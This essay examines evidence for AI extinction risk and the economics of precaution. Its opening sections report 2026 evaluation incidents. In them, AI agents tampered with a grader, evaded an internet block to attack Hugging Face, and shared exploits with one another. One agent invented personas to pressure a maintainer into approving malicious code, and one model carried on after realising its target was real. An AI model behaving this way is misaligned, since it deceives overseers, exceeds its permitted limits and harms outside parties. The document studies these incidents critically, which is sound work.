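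The evidence on deception is mixed. At least 20 percent of the agents showed an interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7 percent managed it in small experiments, but their target was the automated grader. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of attempts to fool people, although they warned that their searches could have missed stronger ones. They found no evidence of a system hiding its aims from people for a long time, which deceptive alignment would require.

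The agents did little to restrain one another. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it". One refused to participate. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher, saying it would be manipulative. Three to six considered alerting a human, but none did. Leonard Dung had suggested that well-behaved AI systems might keep the others in check. These results weaken that idea, but almost all the agents were copies of one model, and a more varied group might behave differently.

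### Two more organizations check their records

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. It found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations, and described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A few days later, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a case of its own, which it described in its *Incident Report*.

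| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the test or review | Tens of thousands of agents | 141,006 runs | 122 runs of seven models |
| Out-of-bounds behavior | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | 6 runs reached three organizations | 19 actions in 10 runs |
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Left open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Product safeguards | Off | Off | Filters against hacking off |
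| How it came to light | Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13, and OpenAI made the connection on July 20 | A review in July of runs going back to April | A security alert, with the tests stopped within an hour |

Anthropic's cases look the most like accidents. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the tests. One model, Mythos 5, published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. It had written early on that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but then concluded that the internet it was using wasn't real, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

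Of the other two models, Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and carried on. The newest model, which Anthropic hadn't released, stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but cautions that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison. It also says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own.

AISI's case is harder to attribute to confusion. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, which occurred in nine of its 43 runs. Most were part of one agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project, in which it invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI had misconfigured some of the prompts, which made the task seem impossible within the rules, but agents also went outside the permitted limits in some runs where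 they had everything they needed. AISI isn't certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

Anthropic's six runs are about one in 23,500, counting every test in which a model might have found a way online. AISI's ten are about one in 12, but AISI gave every agent internet access and a hard task. Because the rate depends so heavily on the setup, we can infer little from either figure about AI in ordinary use.

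### Whether a test can count

Breakthrough Journal compares these episodes to test flights, which push a prototype to extremes to find out where it fails. The comparison fits failures that stay inside the test, but these reached Hugging Face, the organizations in Anthropic's review, and the maintainer whom the AISI agent tried to manipulate, none of whom were part of the experiment. The incidents therefore count as harm outside the laboratory, although the harm was modest and the models weren't in the form that customers use.

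The stronger version of the objection is that, if early results hold up, safeguards make the ordinary commercial product far safer than the July tests suggest. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave a model the instructions and software that surround it in a commercial product, and its tendency to break into other systems fell to less than 1 percent of the original level. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the incident.

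A hundredfold reduction might still not be enough when agents share what they learn. Applied to the 700 attackers, it would have left seven, and in the actual attack a single agent found the way in and shared it with the rest. This calculation is crude, because seven agents would have done less than 700 and the review model might have caught them. But companies also use models internally before release, often with fewer safeguards. AISI concluded that harm may come from this internal use as well as from customers who misuse a finished product.

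It is also unclear what counts as ordinary precautions, though Khlaaf is surely right that OpenAI should have done better. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. Agents had been leaving messages for one another since May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On July 4 the agents' activity brought down part of OpenAI's research system. OpenAI investigated, fixed what it found, and resumed the tests on July 7, the day before the agents reached the internet again.

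This record counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that owners would immediately shut down and redesign a misbehaving system. OpenAI's staff had weeks of small errors to learn from, as Wildavsky would have wanted, but they learned too slowly. Similar people will run the next test, so the problem remains even if one blames the staff instead of the technology.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from a theory of the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued that complex systems with tightly connected parts produce serious accidents sooner or later, however careful the operators are. His theory is gloomier than Khlaaf's view that good engineering would have prevented the attack, though the term "normal accident" may sound reassuring.

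Some ordinary safeguards worked. Hugging Face locked the agents out, AISI stopped its tests within an hour of the alert, and the registry that carried Mythos 5's malicious software removed it automatically after about an hour. Other safeguards failed even though Anthropic's models had used only basic techniques, and neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on an alert human.

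In late September, OpenAI decided not to release its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because internal tests raised safety concerns. The concerns were probably sincere, since shelving a flagship model is an expensive way to advertise it, though someone like Khlaaf might still discount a company's claim that its own product is dangerous. The tests worked as a safeguard by catching a problem before customers had the model. The decision also suggests that two months after the attack on Hugging Face, a leading developer still couldn't get its newest model to behave well enough to sell.

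### Who has checked

Wijk and colleagues took no payment, and their investigation of OpenAI was more independent than a company's report on itself, but it had limits. OpenAI chose the period to be covered and could remove confidential information from the text, though Wijk and colleagues say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They had records from about 1,300 agents, many of them millions of words long, so they had to give most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had misled them. They also couldn't run experiments on the unreleased model behind most of the attack, because they had no access to it.

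According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a full investigation should establish whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which training runs caused the behavior, and whether the company's remedies will work. The first question matters most for extinction risk, but the August investigation covered none of the three.

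The evidence for replication is somewhat stronger. GPT-5.6 Sol went out of bounds in OpenAI's tests and again in AISI's, and Mythos 5 did so in Anthropic's and again in AISI's. AISI is a government body with no product to sell, so it is hard to argue that one company invented or exaggerated the behavior. But nobody has repeated the same experiment under controlled conditions, and all three organizations were running hacking tests with safeguards off. They have replicated the finding that capable models sometimes break the rules of a hacking test, but they have not established whether a model would behave similarly while doing someone's accounts.

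In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) consider how well the book of the same name has aged after one year, and they list the summer's break-ins among the year's events. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the book, so they aren't neutral judges, but they deserve some credit as forecasters. AISI says that deception in pursuit of a goal had been largely theoretical until recently. Most of the people who had theorized about it were worried about extinction. But a warning without a date or probability can't be scored, and this record falls well short of what Narayanan and Kapoor would accept.

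Skeptics have track records too. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of finding it implausible at each stage since 2019 that AI would become much more intelligent. Alexander is arguing against Pinker and may be summarizing him harshly. Pinker mainly argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that later models have been smarter than earlier ones and that this will continue past human level. That doesn't quite answer Pinker, since a smarter system might still lack the facts it needs.

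The Hugging Face agents' behavior gives some support to both of them. The agents spent days trying to fool a grader that wasn't there, which shows the kind of ignorance Pinker has in mind. But they also ran experiments to learn about the grader, and some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could have the results. Needing to experiment slows an AI system down but doesn't necessarily stop it.

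### From breaking into a company to killing everyone

None of the agents came close to threatening humanity. For an incident like this to end in extinction, a system would need to keep pursuing its aims after people discovered it, survive outside its developer's computers, and gain control of something that could kill billions of people. There is less evidence for each of these conditions than for the one before it.

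On July 12, many of the agents' runs ended at the same time, probably because something external shut them down, and the attack faded. When their stolen credentials stopped working, some of the remaining agents attributed this to maintenance and waited, whereas a system intent on survival would presumably have tried harder. AISI has separately found that models are getting much better at the individual steps of copying themselves to other computers, but its tests were simplified and left out most of what defenders would do.

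Other findings point toward slower or smaller dangers. The first sign of a runaway loop of AI self-improvement should be a jump in the pace of AI research, and Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its own research. On misuse, a randomized trial of 153 people, published in 2026, found no significant benefit from AI in laboratory biology on its main measure. A trial of that size can miss a modest effect. It also used models from mid-2025, so it is better evidence about the danger in 2025 than in 2026.

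Some researchers have tried to work out the last step. In a 2025 study described in Breakthrough Journal, the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, tried to show that various extinction scenarios were impossible. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there aren't enough working warheads to kill everyone. It couldn't rule out an AI that heats the planet by secretly producing very potent greenhouse gases. Breakthrough Journal's writers ask why an AI that could secretly take over factories to make gas couldn't also make more warheads.

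This criticism of RAND is fair, but it makes extinction look more possible because it again counts the warheads as a possible means of causing it. Skeptics would do better to ask how an AI would take over factories without anyone noticing. The 2026 incidents don't help answer that question because the agents acted only on computers and through messages to people.

Breakthrough Journal's writers also argue that extinction is the wrong standard. They call a nuclear war caused by AI unthinkable even if it left survivors, and they take seriously the terrible damage that governments and criminals could do with AI. Sunstein's exception starts at hundreds of thousands of deaths, so a skeptic who finds extinction far-fetched but worries about an AI-assisted war or pandemic already accepts a danger large enough to qualify.

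Skorburg's point about reliability explains much of the remaining gap between what has been found and what would convince skeptics. A plan to disempower humanity would have many steps, and a single conspicuous failure could alert everyone. The July agents failed conspicuously and often, and their activity caused an outage days before the attack. But hundreds of agents working together don't all have to be reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached goals its members probably couldn't have reached alone, because when one agent succeeded, the rest could use the result. Having many agents can make up for unreliability when failed attempts have no consequences, as in guessing passwords, but not when a failed attempt reveals the plan.

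The risk of extinction would become much more credible if, for example, a commercial model broke out with its safeguards on, an agent carried a goal from one task to another, or a system hid its aims from people and resumed them after a shutdown. It would become less credible if newer models reliably stopped when they realized that a target was real, as Anthropic's did once, or if outside researchers confirmed OpenAI's hundredfold reduction across many kinds of task.

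### Why few minds have changed

The incidents don't seem to have persuaded the skeptics. Franzen (2026) wrote *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* for the technology site VentureBeat two months after the attack. He mentions that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent, but he still worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Skorburg concedes the most, since he expects the gap between capability and reliability to close eventually, but he is more afraid of what people will do to their own work and institutions to make AI reliable.

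Skeptics may have good reason to remain unconvinced. Suppose that break-ins like these were four times as likely in a world where advanced AI will be very hard to control as in one where it won't. Someone who had put the chance that it will be very hard to control at 20 percent should now put it at 50 percent. Someone who had put it at one in a thousand should move to about four in a thousand, and will sound as skeptical as before. Someone who thinks careless companies would have had such accidents in either world will hardly change their estimate.

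### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities can advance quickly and unexpectedly, while good evidence about the risks takes time to collect. Governments that act early may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared when the danger arrives, or too late to prevent it.

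More careful evidence generally describes older AI, and the incidents of 2026 show how this delay arises. OpenAI traces the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack to May 8, and Wijk and colleagues published on August 26, 110 days later. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. The biology trial has the most rigorous design of any evidence here, but its models were out of date when the results appeared.

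The dilemma is worse for some of the skeptics' standards than for others. Researchers can investigate a mechanism, repeat a test or check whether safeguards hold before anyone gets hurt, and forecasters can build a track record on small events. But evidence of harm outside the laboratory requires someone to be harmed first. In 2026 that harm was limited to a few companies that lost some data and a programmer who had to reject suspicious code. A skeptic who waits for a more impressive demonstration has to assume that the next one will also be small enough to learn from.

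## What cost-benefit calculations say about AI extinction risk

Governments that can't wait for conclusive evidence still have to decide how much to spend on safety. Economists who dislike the precautionary principle usually answer such questions with cost-benefit analysis, and since 2023 several have applied it to AI. If ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports a precaution, a critic of the principle can accept it without making an exception for catastrophes. The calculations fairly consistently support cheap safety measures, but the results on whether to build advanced AI at all vary enormously with the assumptions.

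### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks when faster economic growth would be worth a risk of extinction. He starts with an AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone each year people use it. He made up the 1 percent to illustrate the trade-off.

The values that American regulators put on safety imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average American consumes in a year. A 1 percent risk of extinction is then as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, while the growth from AI is worth 10 percent, so people should use the AI. As they get richer, they value a year of life more relative to consumption, and they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. A 2 percent risk is as bad as losing 12 percent of consumption even at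 the start, so in that case they should never switch the AI on.

How soon they should stop depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The value of life then rises so slowly that they should use the AI for 40 years, by which time they would be 55 times richer and would have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much wellbeing as the one before (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 percent richer and would have run a 4 percent risk.

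The answer also depends on how rich people already are. With a coefficient of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 times a year's consumption. That person should accept even the 2 percent risk, which the average American should refuse. Both would face the same risk of extinction, and the model doesn't determine whose preference should count.

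In Jones's second model, people can either adopt the AI, at a one-time risk of extinction, or continue with 2 percent growth and a life expectancy of 100 years. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

| Risk-aversion coefficient | Growth rises to 10 percent | The same, and life expectancy doubles | Consumption becomes infinite | The same, and life expectancy doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
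| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the middle row, infinite wealth is worth a risk of only 7.1 percent because wellbeing has a ceiling when the coefficient is 2. If an average American's life today scores 6, infinite consumption would raise the score only to 7, so it would be worth a risk of at most one in seven. Ordinary growth would eventually provide much of the same gain without the AI, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7 percent.

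The value of longer lives has no such ceiling. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year, so doubling life expectancy makes a life worth about a third more today. A gain of that size justifies an extinction risk of up to 25 percent even if nobody gets any richer. This is the best economic argument for taking a large risk with AI, but it depends on the very optimistic assumption that medicine will double life expectancy.

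Jones acknowledges that his social planner treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk than the table allows. Jones also leaves out spending on safety and the possibility of waiting until the AI is less dangerous.

### What a delay costs

The table compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, so the option to wait matters a great deal. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post for effective altruists, adds pauses to Jones's model. Its calculation of the best pause originally contained a coding error. A correction in August 2025 reported that some delay is optimal under certain assumptions.

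Jones's own figures allow a rough estimate of the deaths a delay would cause. If advanced AI would halve the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, a one-year delay in a world of eight billion people would lead to about 40 million more deaths. A 0.5 percent chance of extinction has the same expected toll. By this count, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point.

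This calculation leaves out the income people would lose during the pause, which makes pausing look better than it is. It also leaves out future generations and counts every death equally, although most people who die in a given year are old and have fewer years to lose. Those two simplifications make pausing look worse than it is. The largest uncertainty is whether AI would save anything like 40 million people a year. If it would save 4 million, the pause has to lower the risk by only a twentieth of a percentage point, but a pause that doesn't make AI any safer fails the test however few people AI would save.

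### How much to spend on safety

Jones's next paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), assumes that companies will build advanced AI. It starts with the value of a statistical life, which American agencies now put at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the annual GDP per person of $85,000. A country could therefore spend 5 percent of its GDP every year for 20 years to eliminate that risk and come out slightly ahead.

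Jones compares this with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP by cutting back economic activity to avoid a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of the people it threatened. He doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount, but the response shows that a rich country will pay a lot to avoid a risk of this size.

Money probably can't remove the whole risk from AI, so his model includes assumptions about how well it works. In the main calibration:

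- AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction at the end of ten years if nobody spends anything on prevention.
- Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the part that money can eliminate.
- A life is worth $10 million, and future generations count for nothing.

Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year for ten years. He also ran ten million simulations with randomly varied assumptions, including a risk between 0 and 2 percent. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third.

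The main result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. In the model, this spending lowers the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, a reduction worth only $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The formula in Jones's March 2025 draft seems to count ten years of benefits from the spending but only one year of its cost.

If the cost also covers ten years, Jones's assumptions justify spending on safety only when the risk is above about 2.4 percent. The 15.8 percent of GDP he reports for a 1 percent risk would then be right for a 10 percent risk, and the 8.3 percent he reports for a 0.5 percent risk would be right for a 5 percent risk. Jones cites median answers of 5 and 10 percent from a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, though the survey didn't ask about the next ten years. Someone who accepts those answers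 should still want to spend a great deal, but someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent can justify spending only if safety measures work better than Jones assumes.

Such measures probably exist. On Jones's assumptions, the first $10 billion that Americans spend would remove only about 0.01 percent of the risk. A few well-chosen rules, such as requiring companies to test their models and guard them against theft, might reduce the risk much more for the same money. In an article for Stanford's business school, Jones told Gilson (2026) that he can't say exactly what the right number is.

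### Posner's calculation in reverse

Jones asks how much spending a given probability justifies. In *Catastrophe*, Posner proposed the reverse, which he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. It divides what a government already spends on preventing a catastrophe by what the catastrophe would cost. The result is the probability at which that spending would be justified.

Suppose a government spends $60 million a year on preventing some cause of extinction. If the human race is valued at $600 trillion, Posner's figure, the government is acting as if the chance of extinction from that cause were one in 10 million a year. An official who is fairly sure the chance is higher should want to spend more, even if she can't say how much higher it is.

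Like any break-even probability, the figure is higher if the money would remove only part of the risk. The budget may also be small because nobody has found a good way to spend more, rather than because the government thinks the danger is small. The figure also depends on the dollar value placed on each life. At $10 million per life, extinction would cost $80,000 trillion, and the same $60 million would imply a chance of about one in 1.3 billion.

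Posner's 2004 book only touched on superintelligent robots, but Jones lists it among the early warnings about AI, and its method is easy to apply. If the world spent $1 billion a year on preventing extinction from AI, Posner's price for human extinction would imply a yearly chance of one in 600,000. Even the superforecasters' median forecast in the 2022 tournament, 0.38 percent by 2100, works out to roughly one in 20,000 a year. They should therefore want to spend more, if the extra money would remove a reasonable share of the risk.

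### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Both of Jones's papers treat the risk as a fixed number, but people may learn over time how dangerous AI is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how quickly an economy should adopt a technology while still learning about its dangers. Each industry can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that leads to a disaster. If the disaster comes, some of the industries that switched can't switch back, and they keep suffering damage.

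In Acemoglu and Lensman's main example, there is a 20 percent chance that the flaw exists, and if it does, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Each year without a disaster is therefore mild evidence of safety, and the chance that the flaw exists falls to about 8 percent after 20 such years and about 3 percent after 40. If the disaster happened, half the industries that had switched would be unable to go back, and the damage in an industry would be one to five times the value of what it produces. They find that industries should switch gradually, starting with the least dangerous, and that the whole economy should take about 40 years to adopt a technology that raises growth from 2 percent to 2.6 percent.

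If the technology raises growth to 3.8 percent, adoption should take almost 60 years. The wait is longer for a more capable technology because the damage it could do also grows faster. Faster growth also puts more of its total benefit in the distant future, so missing a few early years loses relatively little. When the possible damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth instead favors quicker adoption.

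Companies won't wait this long on their own, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing each industry's use of the technology according to the harm it is expected to do to other people. If regulators can't set a separate tax for every industry, they can keep the technology out of the most dangerous ones until it has a longer safety record.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model that people learn about harms at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this lab learning and thinks that people often discover harms only by using a technology widely.

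In an invented example based on his model, a technology would bring $10 billion of benefits in each of two periods, but has a 26 percent chance of also doing $40 billion of damage in each. If nobody could learn whether the damage is real, adopting the technology would lose $0.4 billion per period on average, so society should refuse it. Now suppose that full use in the first period reveals whether the damage is real, and that half use has a 50 percent chance of revealing the damage if it is real.

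| What society does in the first period | Can it withdraw the technology? | Expected gain over both periods |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses it and never adopts it | Not relevant | $0 |
| Adopts it fully | Yes | $7 billion |
| Adopts it fully | No | −$0.8 billion |
| Adopts it halfway, then fully if no damage appears | No | $1.35 billion |

If society can withdraw the technology, it should adopt it everywhere at once, because it will either keep something useful or stop after one bad period. If society can't withdraw it, a partial trial is better than adopting it everywhere or not at all. Gans finds that learning through use makes pessimists adopt a technology sooner, as in this case, but makes optimists more cautious when they can't reverse their decision.

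Neither model describes extinction well. Acemoglu and Lensman have in mind harms such as disinformation and cyberattacks, which an industry avoids if it doesn't adopt the technology, but no industry could avoid extinction that way. Years without a disaster, which their model treats as evidence of safety, would also be weaker evidence if each new generation of AI brought dangers that the last one didn't have.

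Gans's argument for moving quickly doesn't apply to extinction, because it requires a second period in which society can use what it learned in the first. It may still apply to smaller failures that happen before then. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI learned a good deal about its training methods that it might not have learned in a laboratory. But it could also have learned from fewer agents under tighter controls, which would have been the partial trial in Gans's terms.

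### The dismal theorem

All these models use a definite probability and a finite loss. Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, thought that cost-benefit analysis could badly mislead when the worst outcomes have neither. His paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) presents a result that became known as the dismal theorem.

The total expected loss depends on how quickly outcomes become less likely as they get worse. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of losing $1 trillion, and each successive outcome involves a loss ten times as large. If each outcome is also 20 times less likely than the last, the expected losses are $100 billion, $50 billion, $25 billion and so on, and the total never passes $200 billion. If each is only five times less likely, the expected losses are $100 billion, $200 billion, $400 billion and so on, and the total has no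 limit. An analyst who leaves out the most extreme outcomes would get roughly the right answer in the first case and a meaningless one in the second.

Weitzman says a distribution has a "fat tail" when the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. In his model, the harm to people's wellbeing grows exponentially as conditions get worse, so the probabilities don't fall fast enough to offset it. He argues that limited experience tends to produce fat tails, because nobody has observed enough extreme events to know how rare they are. For climate change, he guesses there is a 5 percent chance that the planet eventually warms by more than 10°C and a 1 percent chance that it warms by more than 20°C. He calls these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

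*Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, described the theorem as an argument against applying cost-benefit analysis to such disasters. Weitzman's conclusion was milder. He avoided the infinite answer by putting a very large but finite value on the survival of civilization, much as regulators put one on a life. Cost-benefit analysis can then be used, but the result depends heavily on that value and on the probabilities of outcomes far outside anyone's experience.

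William Nordhaus, who built the first economic models of climate change, agrees that the choice of probability distribution is important. But his paper *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions that many uncertain situations don't meet. People must be strongly averse to risk, the probability distribution must have a fat tail, and there must be no limit on possible losses.

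The theorem fails for AI extinction because that last condition doesn't hold. For the people alive, no outcome is worse than extinction, so the series of ever-worse outcomes stops there. Jones's model gives death a value of zero, so people lose only the finite value of the rest of their lives. The theorem applies better to a collapse that leaves survivors in extreme poverty, because the usual formulas can rate such poverty as infinitely worse than death. That result seems to be mostly a fault in the formulas. Counting unlimited future generations could also make the loss from extinction infinite, but that is an ethical choice and doesn't follow from fat tails.

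Weitzman's warning about evidence does apply to AI. He could average 22 published studies of how the climate responds to carbon dioxide. AI researchers have no comparable studies, so they know even less about how fast the probability of a disaster falls as its severity increases.

### What an agency can calculate without probabilities

An agency that has no reliable probabilities can still evaluate a risk without inventing them. Farber complains that the White House, in its guidance, told American agencies to describe several scenarios in such cases but not what to do with the results, and he suggests some methods.

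The simplest one is a compromise between maximin and optimism. Officials calculate how a policy would turn out under the most hopeful and the most alarming models they find credible, then take a weighted average of the two results. The weight on the alarming result is called alpha, and an alpha of 1 means looking only at the worst case.

Suppose the hopeful model puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and the alarming one puts it at 5 percent. Suppose also that extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion and that a $10 trillion precaution would remove a tenth of the risk. Under the alarming model, the precaution reduces the expected loss from $400 trillion to $370 trillion, including its own cost, for a net gain of $30 trillion. Under the hopeful model, it prevents very little expected loss, so the net loss is almost $10 trillion. The gain outweighs the loss if alpha,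 the weight on the alarming model, is more than a quarter.

Farber likes this method because it is easy to understand and leaves the value judgment to officials whom the public can hold responsible. But a weight of 25 percent on a 5 percent chance comes to 1.25 percent, which is the break-even probability for this precaution. Officials who choose an alpha are in effect choosing a probability, even if they think of it as a degree of pessimism. The method does make that choice easier to see and argue about.

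The RAND Corporation's method, Robust Decision Making, does more to avoid it. Analysts test a policy in hundreds or thousands of imagined futures, find those where it does badly, then revise it and test it again. They want a policy that does tolerably well in nearly all of them, even if it isn't the best in any. A rule that makes AI companies report accidents would probably qualify, since it does little harm if AI is safe and helps if it isn't. A permanent ban does badly in every future where AI would have been safe, as does having no rules in those where AI is unsafe.

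Climate analysts can use physical models to work out what happens in each possible future. An agency assessing AI would have to make up much more of each one and could easily leave out the future that matters. Farber also describes a simpler rule, in which officials reject any policy that lets the chance of a disaster rise above a set limit. This rule is little help when officials know nothing about the probability.

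### Which results survive other assumptions

Of these results, the decision to build advanced AI or stop changes most with the assumptions. The extinction risk that Jones calculates as acceptable ranges from under 1 percent to over 99 percent, depending on how people value extra wealth, whether AI lengthens lives and how much the future counts. A lower discount rate can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 and infinite wealth, it reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lives stay the same length, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI doubles life expectancy, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, because the extra years also become more valuable.

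The case for spending on safety is much less sensitive to the discount rate. Raising the rate in Jones's formula from 1 percent to 7 percent lowers the spending figure from 15.8 percent of GDP to about 9 percent. The drop is limited because the danger he considers is only ten years away and most of the benefit goes to people already alive. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending to prevent catastrophes in general, without the view that the far future should dominate today's decisions. They add that democratic governments can't base policy on that view, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people now.

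The probability of extinction and the effectiveness of the spending matter far more. Spending 1 percent of GDP on safety for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, so if a life is valued at $10 million, the spending has to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.085 percentage points to be worth its cost. That seems possible if the chance is 1 percent, since it means removing about a twelfth of the risk, but not if the chance is 0.1 percent, since it means removing 85 percent. A $10 billion program costs each American about $29, so even at a 0.1 percent chance it is worth its cost if it removes 0.3 percent of the risk. Cheap measures are therefore worth their cost under a wide range of assumptions, but not if the probability is near zero or the program does nothing.

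The conclusion that companies will move too fast depends least on the numbers, because it requires only that they don't pay for all the harm they might cause. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this in their model, and Jones thinks the actions of AI laboratories almost certainly impose large costs on other people. Gans models an opposite effect, in which a company that adopts AI early bears the cost of its own mistakes while its rivals learn from them for free. This may well make companies too cautious about ordinary mistakes, but not about extinction, because no company could pay for that harm.

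## How free-market critics of precaution have judged AI extinction risk since 2023

Free-market critics of precaution prefer courts, competition and voluntary standards to the taxes or rules that economists usually recommend when they think companies won't pay for the harm they cause. Most of the critics discussed here oppose precautionary regulation of AI, but few reach that view by comparing an extinction scenario with a catastrophe exception they accept. They more often argue that regulation would fail or do greater harm, which could be true even if the danger is large.

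### Thierer on robots and superintelligence

Thierer has the most explicit test for precaution, so his writing on AI best shows whether the critics apply one. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he reserves the most extreme controls for harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic "or directly threatening to life and limb". He thinks autonomous weapons pass this test because their unrestricted use would clearly be catastrophic, and that some police profiling software may pass too. He says the vast majority of AI isn't like this and shouldn't be treated like a hand grenade. The essay doesn't discuss superintelligence.

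As in his book, he does not make clear whether a harm must meet every condition. If one is enough, even car crashes qualify, since they threaten life and limb. If all are required, AI extinction fails on probability, but nobody has shown that a catastrophe from killer robots is highly probable either, and biased police software is hardly catastrophic in the way extinction is. In practice he seems to use a looser standard, which a technology meets if people can see how it would cause terrible harm.

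A year later, Thierer (2023) turned to superintelligence in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the free-market R Street Institute. He repeats the list of conditions, then calls the risks from killer robots tangible, irreversible and catastrophic, without mentioning probability or immediacy, and accepts that some precautionary regulation may be necessary. But the two questions he sets out to answer about AI are how practical global controls would be and whether they might create even bigger existential risks. He does not set out to answer whether extinction by a superintelligent system would meet his test, and he mostly rejects the proposed regulations before reaching that question.

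He comes closest to applying the test when he contrasts drones, which are "tangible and trackable", with intangible computer code. In his test, though, "tangible" describes the harm, and human extinction would be a tangible harm even if code caused it. His contrast shows that superintelligence may be harder to regulate than drones, which matters for choosing a precaution but doesn't make the danger less serious.

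### Whether regulation would be the greater danger

Thierer's argument about regulation is strongest against a worldwide ban. He expects no major power to stop developing AI while its rivals continue, perhaps secretly. Enforcing a ban would require monitoring laboratories and computers everywhere. Bostrom has discussed such surveillance as a way to stop people from using dangerous technologies. Thierer replies that rogue states and terrorists would evade it, and that it would discourage useful research and could lead to global totalitarianism.

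The break-even formula supports part of this argument. A treaty that the most dangerous developers ignore reduces the risk very little, so even a high probability of extinction might not justify an expensive one. Thierer's warning about totalitarianism also fits Sunstein's qualification that a precaution shouldn't create a catastrophic risk of its own.

Some people who fear extinction have proposed measures that invite this objection. Reason magazine quotes advocates who want an international coalition to destroy rogue data centers, with airstrikes if necessary and even at the risk of nuclear war. They also claim that their measures "won't make much of a difference in most people's daily lives". That may be true if every country complies, but it leaves out the possible war. Anyone who thinks extinction from AI is likely enough could still favor such a policy, but they have to weigh that risk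 against the risk of nuclear war.

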